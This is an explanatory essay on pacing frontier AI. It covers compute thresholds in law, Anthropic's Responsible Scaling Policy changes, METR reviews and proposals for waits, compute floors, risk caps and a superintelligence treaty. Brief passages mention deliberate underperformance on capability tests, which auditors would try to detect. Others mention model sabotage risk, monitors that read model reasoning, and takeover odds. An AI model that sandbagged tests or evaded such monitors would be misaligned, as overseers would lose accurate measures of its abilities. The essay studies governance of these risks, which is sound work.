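A legal schedule for AI also has to specify which models it covers, and most laws do this by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models above 10^26, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. State laws such as California's also set the threshold at 10^26. The earlier example of ten thousand chips running for a hundred days comes to 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above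 the European threshold and below the American one.

One way a fixed compute threshold goes out of date is that developers use more compute each year, so a threshold that once covered a few exceptional models ends up covering ordinary ones. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, which is the difference between the European and American thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (April 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would have crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

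For this reason Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. The Act lets the Commission update the figure but contains no formula for doing so. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, though, and the Commission can classify a model below it as a systemic risk on other evidence, with advice from its expert panel. The state laws have no equivalent, so they don't cover a model below their threshold, whatever it can do.

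The opposite problem became clear in December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less", and reports that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. One reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the company said only "most".

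Better training methods explain much of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about 15 months. Lowering the American threshold to the European one would therefore give lawmakers little more than a year before models with today's frontier abilities fell below it again.

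Anthropic called a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported California's bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

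The venture investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He argues that the bill, which sets a compute threshold of 10^25, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups. The forecast of 103 to 306 models suggests that he has a point, although a revenue test like New York's would spare small companies. Such a test could also exempt dangerous models, since a small company can own one.

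Both sides rely on figures that nobody outside the companies can check. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all depend on developers' own reports and have no independent way to verify them. Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by splitting the work among several companies.

### Compute spent after training

A trained model can also do more when its user runs it with more compute. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model it tested could finish the task with fewer than 30 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A test that allowed fewer tokens would have made the same models look incapable of the task.

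A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the compute used to run a model, and adding the two together would not help. Suppose each token takes 10^13 operations, a generous figure even for a very large model. The 30 million tokens then take 3 × 10^20 operations, about three millionths of the American threshold, so the compute that separated failure from success in the institute's test would barely change the total.

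A model can stay on the same side of a legal threshold for its whole life while what people can do with it grows. This growth also happens after release, when the developer may no longer control how others use the model. The Hugging Face break-in involved several hundred agents, according to KultureGeek, and whoever runs a model chooses the number of agents each time.

The revoked American order came closer to covering this, because it also required reports on computer clusters with a capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second and very fast connections between the machines. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in under twelve days, whether its owner is training one model or running thousands of copies of another.

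## Thresholds and goals that AI developers set for themselves

A developer can also set its own threshold, announce what it will do on reaching it, and decide for itself when it has reached it. Anthropic has done this for longer than any other company. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, so its record is the best available evidence on advisory steps in AI. California can now penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, but for most of the three years since Anthropic first published its policy, nobody outside the company could act on a breach.

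### Safeguards before capability

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. For example, if tests show that a model can almost help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company needs filters that block such requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. If either isn't ready, training stops until both are.

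Anthropic's policy set no dates, but the company had a reason to finish safeguards promptly because delays would hold up its next model. Tests therefore had to detect that a model was approaching a threshold before the model crossed it. Anthropic promised to retest every three months and to leave a margin wide enough for a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods).

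A year later, Anthropic (2026) listed on its policy page where it had fallen short. One round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged the risk minimal in each case. It then lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates, whereas a regulated plant could not have rewritten a step it had missed. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to rush, which is plausible given what happened to drug reviews near their deadlines.

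Anthropic made two further changes in 2025. In March it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this change when the company released Claude 4 Opus that May. Also in May, when Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came from many people getting around the filters, and that a single dishonest employee would hardly affect that danger.

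Other companies copied the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with such frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic, so at least four of the sixteen still had none a year after the deadline. Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to keep, and the count doesn't cover the rest.

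### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old policy had combined the two. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections against novices making known weapons, and would extend them to more uses if models could help expert teams create new weapons. In that case, it recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves, but it no longer promises to reach that level alone.

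Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Two of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, and both depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. An amendment in April made explicit that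 the company may still choose to pause.

The old policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions. A footnote in the first version allowed this in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended it to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if others didn't follow, but it now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if others do.

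Version 3.0 replaced the pause with a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, most of which have dates. The policy describes these goals as "not hard commitments", so they are advisory milestones.

### Eight months of dated goals

The table lists the goals that Anthropic has finished, moved or withdrawn. The dates and outcomes come from the company's own log and from its *Previous goals* (2026), which keeps the old wording of each goal.

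| Goal | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start up to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Inventory and cost estimate for an extremely secure version of its systems | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
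| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Checks that Claude's training and behaviour follow its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Withdrawn on 19 October, partly done |
| Automated search for ways round the weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |

The last goal is the most convincing success because Anthropic had set the standard for comparison in advance. The new system had to find holes in Anthropic's filters at least as well as the outsiders the company pays to do this. Anthropic tested the system on eight questions against three generations of filter, and it matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. The system took a day or two, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

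The postponed goal is harder to judge. Ten days before the date, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months, saying that the same people would do more good on general security improvements. It later called the goal broadly achieved, but acknowledged that it had built the software side and largely left out the physical security. The withdrawn goal included testing Anthropic's own safety arguments against deliberately misaligned models, and the company did less of this than it had planned. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews missed.

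In the policy, the company says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. An outsider can't tell a change of priorities from a failure by reading the log. Still, Anthropic published the old date, the new date and a reason each time, which compares well with the corporate emissions targets that disappeared without a reported outcome.

Several goals are still open. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development, use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage, and automate its investigations of attacks by users. In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) also promised a proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December 2026 and one on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. The second promise requires it only to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it has none.

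### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the old policy did well while its safeguards were within reach. Filters against weapons requests need many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and he credits the policy with getting them to do so. But the next levels implied protection from the best-resourced attackers in the world, which Karnofsky doesn't think any company could achieve in the time available without stopping for years. That left staff with no sensible first step and gave the company a reason to find that its models were still below the threshold. California's early quota for electric cars had a similar flaw.

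He adds that evidence of danger may not arrive when expected. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped in that position would struggle to persuade others to stop too.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, kept it and used the exit, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that the company would pause. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the risk seriously and might have moved others to act,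 which Anthropic won't achieve by reporting high risk while carrying on. They also think Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

The critics care more about what people believed between 2023 and 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replying to someone who doubted that the policy would ever stop the company. Hubinger pointed to its text: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". He also cited the promise to define conditions for the next level in advance, which Anthropic dropped in March 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, had called it empty from the start and asked people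 to remember who was right.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Karnofsky accepts that the company let people form a false impression. They still dispute how much harm breaking the promises did. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on them, that breaking them makes later trust and coordination harder, and that from now on there are "only statements of intent". Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example is a close parallel. Pausing was the best plan to announce in 2023, when the announcement required no sacrifice, but in 2026 the company judged it a bad plan to carry out. An outside party with the power to enforce the promise would have changed that calculation, but the policy never created one.

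### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic worries about models that speed up AI research, because abilities could then grow faster than anyone can test them. It added a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher. Crossing it would oblige Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The upper threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

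On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the lower threshold and kept the upper one. Anthropic published the report it had promised on the risk of sabotage by the model, but the affirmative case became a recommendation to the industry.

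Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at double the earlier rate of progress, if automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much compute and becomes three times as efficient with it, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's output wouldn't be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as the supply of chips.

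That version took effect in July 2026 and narrowed the threshold slightly. The threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady because something else had slowed. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend is no sign of runaway progress.

Its Risk Report came out the next month. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one. The company told the public that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a non-profit evaluator, used figures from the private report to calculate 1.97 for one of the main indicators.

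In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

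On the same day, METR published its own estimate. Its main figure, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on a broad set of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy together and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

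An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of the threshold, so no measurement available in 2026 could have settled whether it had been met. The policy left that judgement to the company. A few days before METR's report, Anthropic had told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons, which were its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the technical report describes a single model and the prospectus describes the company's whole research effort.

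Anthropic moved from "not yet" to "met" in about three months. It had trained new internal models in that time, so better evidence may explain the change. But the two statements also appeared in different kinds of document. A company loses some reputation if it misleads readers of a voluntary report, but it can be sued if it misleads investors in a prospectus. METR's report also came out between the two amendments, and outsiders cannot tell which of these factors mattered most.

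Crossing the threshold triggers five duties under the policy:

- complete significant projects in advanced security
- keep and analyse records of all critical AI development
- carry out systematic alignment assessments, including attempts to fool them
- build an internal team or system that beats outsiders at finding holes in the filters
- report on all of this, with review by at least one independent party

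On 10 November Anthropic had declared the security projects and the search for holes complete, with the full records not due until January. The assessments continued, but the company had withdrawn the dated goal for them three weeks earlier. In the Roadmap it had expected to finish most of this work by the time AI could automate research, which it thought possible as soon as early 2027, but the threshold was met before the work was done. A missing safeguard at a threshold meant stopping under the logic of 2023, but under version 3.4 it means finishing the work. The gap may turn out to be harmless, because the threshold was met on the expectation of future models and the company has some time before they exist. Even so, this was the first real test of the new design at its most serious threshold.

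### What outsiders were able to see

During its eleven-week study, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates and interviews with researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster, and he promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. His reason is serious, because the risk METR describes would grow if everybody knew how to achieve the same acceleration. The public therefore has a trustworthy verdict without most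 of the evidence for it.

Access has varied between reviews. For a shorter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing. So far the company has invited more outside review than its policy requires. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission, asks for one.

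The reports have also told outsiders things they would not otherwise know. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong, because the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. Without the published threshold, METR would have had no standard by which to say that the company was understating its speed.

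### Pauses that nobody else can time

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves twice as fast as before, a six-week pause would lose about as much progress as a three-month pause at the old pace. The actual loss is smaller because the company continues to improve its existing models in the meantime.

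The other measure is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer. The voluntary wait delays research only slightly. If a new model makes research 20% faster than its predecessor, 14 days of work with the old model would take just under 12 days with the new one, so the company loses a little over two days. The wait is useful mainly for what testers might find during those two weeks.

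The newsletter Tech Trenches asks how outsiders would know that either pause had happened. Outsiders did not see the original November start date and will not see the January one. Anthropic is the only source for both dates, and it decides when the security work is good enough to begin. The strongest evidence that the delay is real is again the prospectus, which in October, a month before the essay, listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. A false statement there would have been costly. Releases are easier to follow, and the company's new models went on sale in September and November, in the weeks when it was calling for a slower pace.

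Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The two pauses go slightly further than that. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. According to Tech Trenches, that pledge has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcer, so no one could ever show that OpenAI had broken it.

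Anthropic's 14-day commitment is at least precise enough that a breach could be identified. But it exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and the company itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research, though the same experiment can serve both. Amodei has promised to let independent evaluators into the company with access close to an employee's, and he suggests that one of them could judge whether a project qualifies for the exemption. That evaluator could check a record of every job that used the new model in its first two weeks, but the essay doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping one.

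## Should thresholds for AI developers be binding, advisory or absent?

Anthropic alone decided when its voluntary pauses would end, because nobody outside the company could enforce them. Most proposals for pacing AI would give that power to an outside body, usually a government. They differ on what should trigger a step, which could be the size of a training run, a model's abilities, the state of its safeguards or the size of the company. Other people want either no legal steps or a single permanent ban.

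### A compulsory wait and a power to block

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier, whose five principles the Japanese site Mynavi News describes in detail:

- Developers assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, start using it internally and release it, and they publish serious incidents.
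- A government agency, or testers it approves, tests and audits the models, and the authorities can stop a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- After a large jump in ability, a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor, and the agency can extend the wait.
- A model that reaches a given level of ability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop its training or release.

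Unlike the EU's main duties on models, which begin at release, Amodei's rules would start with training.

The wait would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose the last generation of models took 180 days of research and the new model doubles the researchers' speed. The next generation would then take 90 days. With a 90-day wait, the researchers do half the work at the old speed and the rest in 45 days, so it takes 135 days, still less than the previous 180. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" for this reason, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The wait causes a longer delay when AI contributes more to research. It delays the developer by 45 days in this example, but would delay it by only 15 if the new model sped up research by 20%.

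The power to block a model depends on standards that somebody has to write first. Late or missing standards undermined both the EU's high-risk rules and the American smog milestones. A law like Amodei's would therefore need a date for completing the standards as well as a date for the duty to take effect.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that the reports and audits would constrain companies much. The major laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, and he can't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. Anthropic itself wrote a separate safety framework to satisfy California's law, alongside the policy it follows. He also says laboratories have given embedded evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

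The EPA hesitated to ban new building across whole cities, but an agency could bring itself to block a new AI model, because the developer could keep selling its existing ones. Enforcement would be harder if every leading developer reached the threshold within a few months and none had adequate safeguards. The agency would have to block all of their new models, and the developers could lobby Congress together for relief, as the railroads did in 2015.

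### Compute floors, a nine-month lag and a cap on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers more detailed proposals, with four options for the American government. The group, which forecasts AI progress, wrote them in summer 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI research.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Companies could generate training data in advance, much as truck operators bought early, but they couldn't train a new frontier model until the pause ended.

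A longer-lasting option is to set floors on how a company divides its compute, with at least 70% serving outside customers and at least 25% going to safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for building better models, or 50,000 chips for a developer with a million. The group assumes that the published safety research would also improve models as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share for improving models is about 10%.

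If companies had to publish the research, auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. That judgment is also the weak point of Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would pay for all of it and share the results with its rivals. But companies would keep their best methods out of anything they had to publish, which would make the safety research less useful. The group would therefore start with a floor of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the floor once the system worked.

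Instead of floors, the government could require companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. That is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's wait. The public would probably get new models before the developers' own researchers could use them. Any model that might sabotage research or shape its successor would also get the chance later. The lag would have little effect if AI turns out to speed up research only slightly, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to object. The rule would have to define "finished training" carefully, or a developer could declare a model finished and keep improving it.

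In the group's forecasting model, the nine-month lag would allow faster progress than the compute floors at lower levels of ability, and slower progress at higher levels. A constant compute share adds time mostly early, but the group most wants extra time late, when the risks are higher and AI can help more with safety research. The projections use two members' median assumptions about how quickly AI would otherwise improve. The projections for the floors also assume that the rules start once AI fully automates software engineering.

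The group thinks its last option would be best if a government could run it well. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that its work in the coming months would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum for that chance, such as 1% a month. This is a safety threshold, so a developer could go faster by using safer methods.

To illustrate the cap, the group supposes that AI takes a year and a half at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating top human experts at virtually all mental work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time at 75%, and supposes that the cap would reduce this to about 40%. With three frontier developers, a 40% risk averages roughly 1% a month for each. These figures are consistent if the period lasts 17 months, because the three firms would together run a 1% risk 51 times, and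 the chance of avoiding a takeover every time is 0.99 to the power of 51, or 60%. By the same calculation, the full-speed risk is about 2.5% a month for each firm.

A monthly cap doesn't limit the total risk. If the cap stretched the period to 30 months, three firms each at 1% a month would reach a total of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly cap of just under 0.6%. A limit on the whole period, like Britain's carbon budgets, would solve this but would let firms take most of their risk in the final months.

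The group offers these numbers only as an example and is very unsure how hard the problem is. Nobody can measure such risks to a fraction of a percent, since even METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had a wide margin of error. The cap is also lax by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a cap of 1% a month allows nearly 14,000 times that risk per hour.

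The compute floors are easier to check, but they are prone to the ratchet effect. The government would measure models' abilities and tighten the floors if progress was too fast, so developers would have an incentive to make their models score badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training a model further on research tasks to see whether its scores jump, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

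The group would start strict pacing when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. In summer 2026 its members' median estimates for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether to slow down immediately. They all favoured starting trials at once, such as a floor of 5% to 20% for safety research, partly because developers may have passed a more dangerous threshold by the time people agree that they have reached this one.

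### A treaty with two limits on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt that could last for decades. They want the United States and China to lead a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The upper limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. The training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would have banned it.

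The treaty would also limit unmonitored sites to 16 advanced chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in almost two years. A hidden site of that size could therefore break the monitoring rule but would be of little use for a banned run.

Governments would look for larger sites through chip sales, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a global compute limit, enforced through chip supply and licensing or through controls on the hardware itself. Inspectors can look for the thousands of specialised chips that frontier training needs, much as CFCs could be detected in the air under the ozone treaty.

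Compute limits alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a legal run at the upper limit could match a model that needs 9 × 10^24 operations today. A single invention can have nearly as large an effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances general AI, though they accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

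The halt has no end date. Governments would lift it when conditions improved, for example after years of successful alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing today, so they suggest starting with shared information and other confidence-building measures. In the full 2025 draft of the agreement, they describe their numbers as guesses. They take the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, although India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving.

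The chemical weapons treaty kept two rivals working towards the same goal, but their delays in destroying old stockpiles were much easier to tolerate than a breach of a superintelligence treaty would be. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence, built by anyone, would be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

They also warn against waiting, because once a model can do much of AI research by itself, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people run models, which takes more intrusive inspection. Anthropic says it has met its threshold for automated research, so a treaty would probably now need those extra controls.

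### Limits that companies agree on

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It proposes "evolving limits" on how far AI can exceed people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

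The main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every word fragment that might come next, and a lower perplexity means that it gave, on average, a higher probability to the fragment that did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The scores are logarithms, measured on OpenAI's internal code. The middle column converts them into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

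| Score | Probability given to the right fragment | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects further surprising abilities in the last range but can't say which, because nobody could have predicted the earlier ones from the scores. He proposes that developers agree on a common limit and stay below it until they can monitor AI much better. He suggests that one possible condition for exceeding the limit is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

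Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without a published figure, their proposal is not yet even an advisory milestone. Developers might also decide for themselves when confidence had grown enough to loosen a limit. Anthropic changed its pause commitment in that way once keeping it became burdensome.

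The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains no thresholds or dates. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. Each signatory company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work.

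President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency and sets no standards for what the auditors must test, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Trump's AI Accord*. The signatories, however, accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

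The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, might punish a company for breaking a public promise. Because an outsider could then act on a breach, the accord would be partly binding whatever its signatories intended. But Cato also asks who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a clean audit protects a company from prosecution, and what happens to a new developer that never signed. It worries that the executive branch could choose almost any sanction, including export controls that amount to a ban, as it says happened to Anthropic's models.

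Advisory targets seem to work better when someone monitors them and can complain if they are missed, as drug companies do with the FDA's review dates. Under the accord, auditors and board committees would do the monitoring, but the developer hires the auditors and the committees are part of its own board. Outsiders would learn of a failure only if somebody published the findings.

Governments have made a similar advisory proposal. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 leaders asked United Nations members in September to consider a body that would bring governments together when AI crosses defined capability thresholds. The immediate result would be a meeting, which could still give early warning. However, the leaders have not chosen the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

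### Duties on companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a former US government adviser on AI, would leave the development of AI unregulated. In *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in October 2025, he proposed a bill that would require companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Companies with widely used chatbots would have to publish how they intend the chatbots to behave. Courts would deal with actual harm under ordinary liability law, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years.

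Ball's trigger is the company's research budget, regardless of its models' properties. A company that spends billions is covered even if its models fall below the compute thresholds in state laws, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did. The duty can also apply to what the company does before releasing a model. As with a revenue test, a small company with a dangerous model would not be covered.

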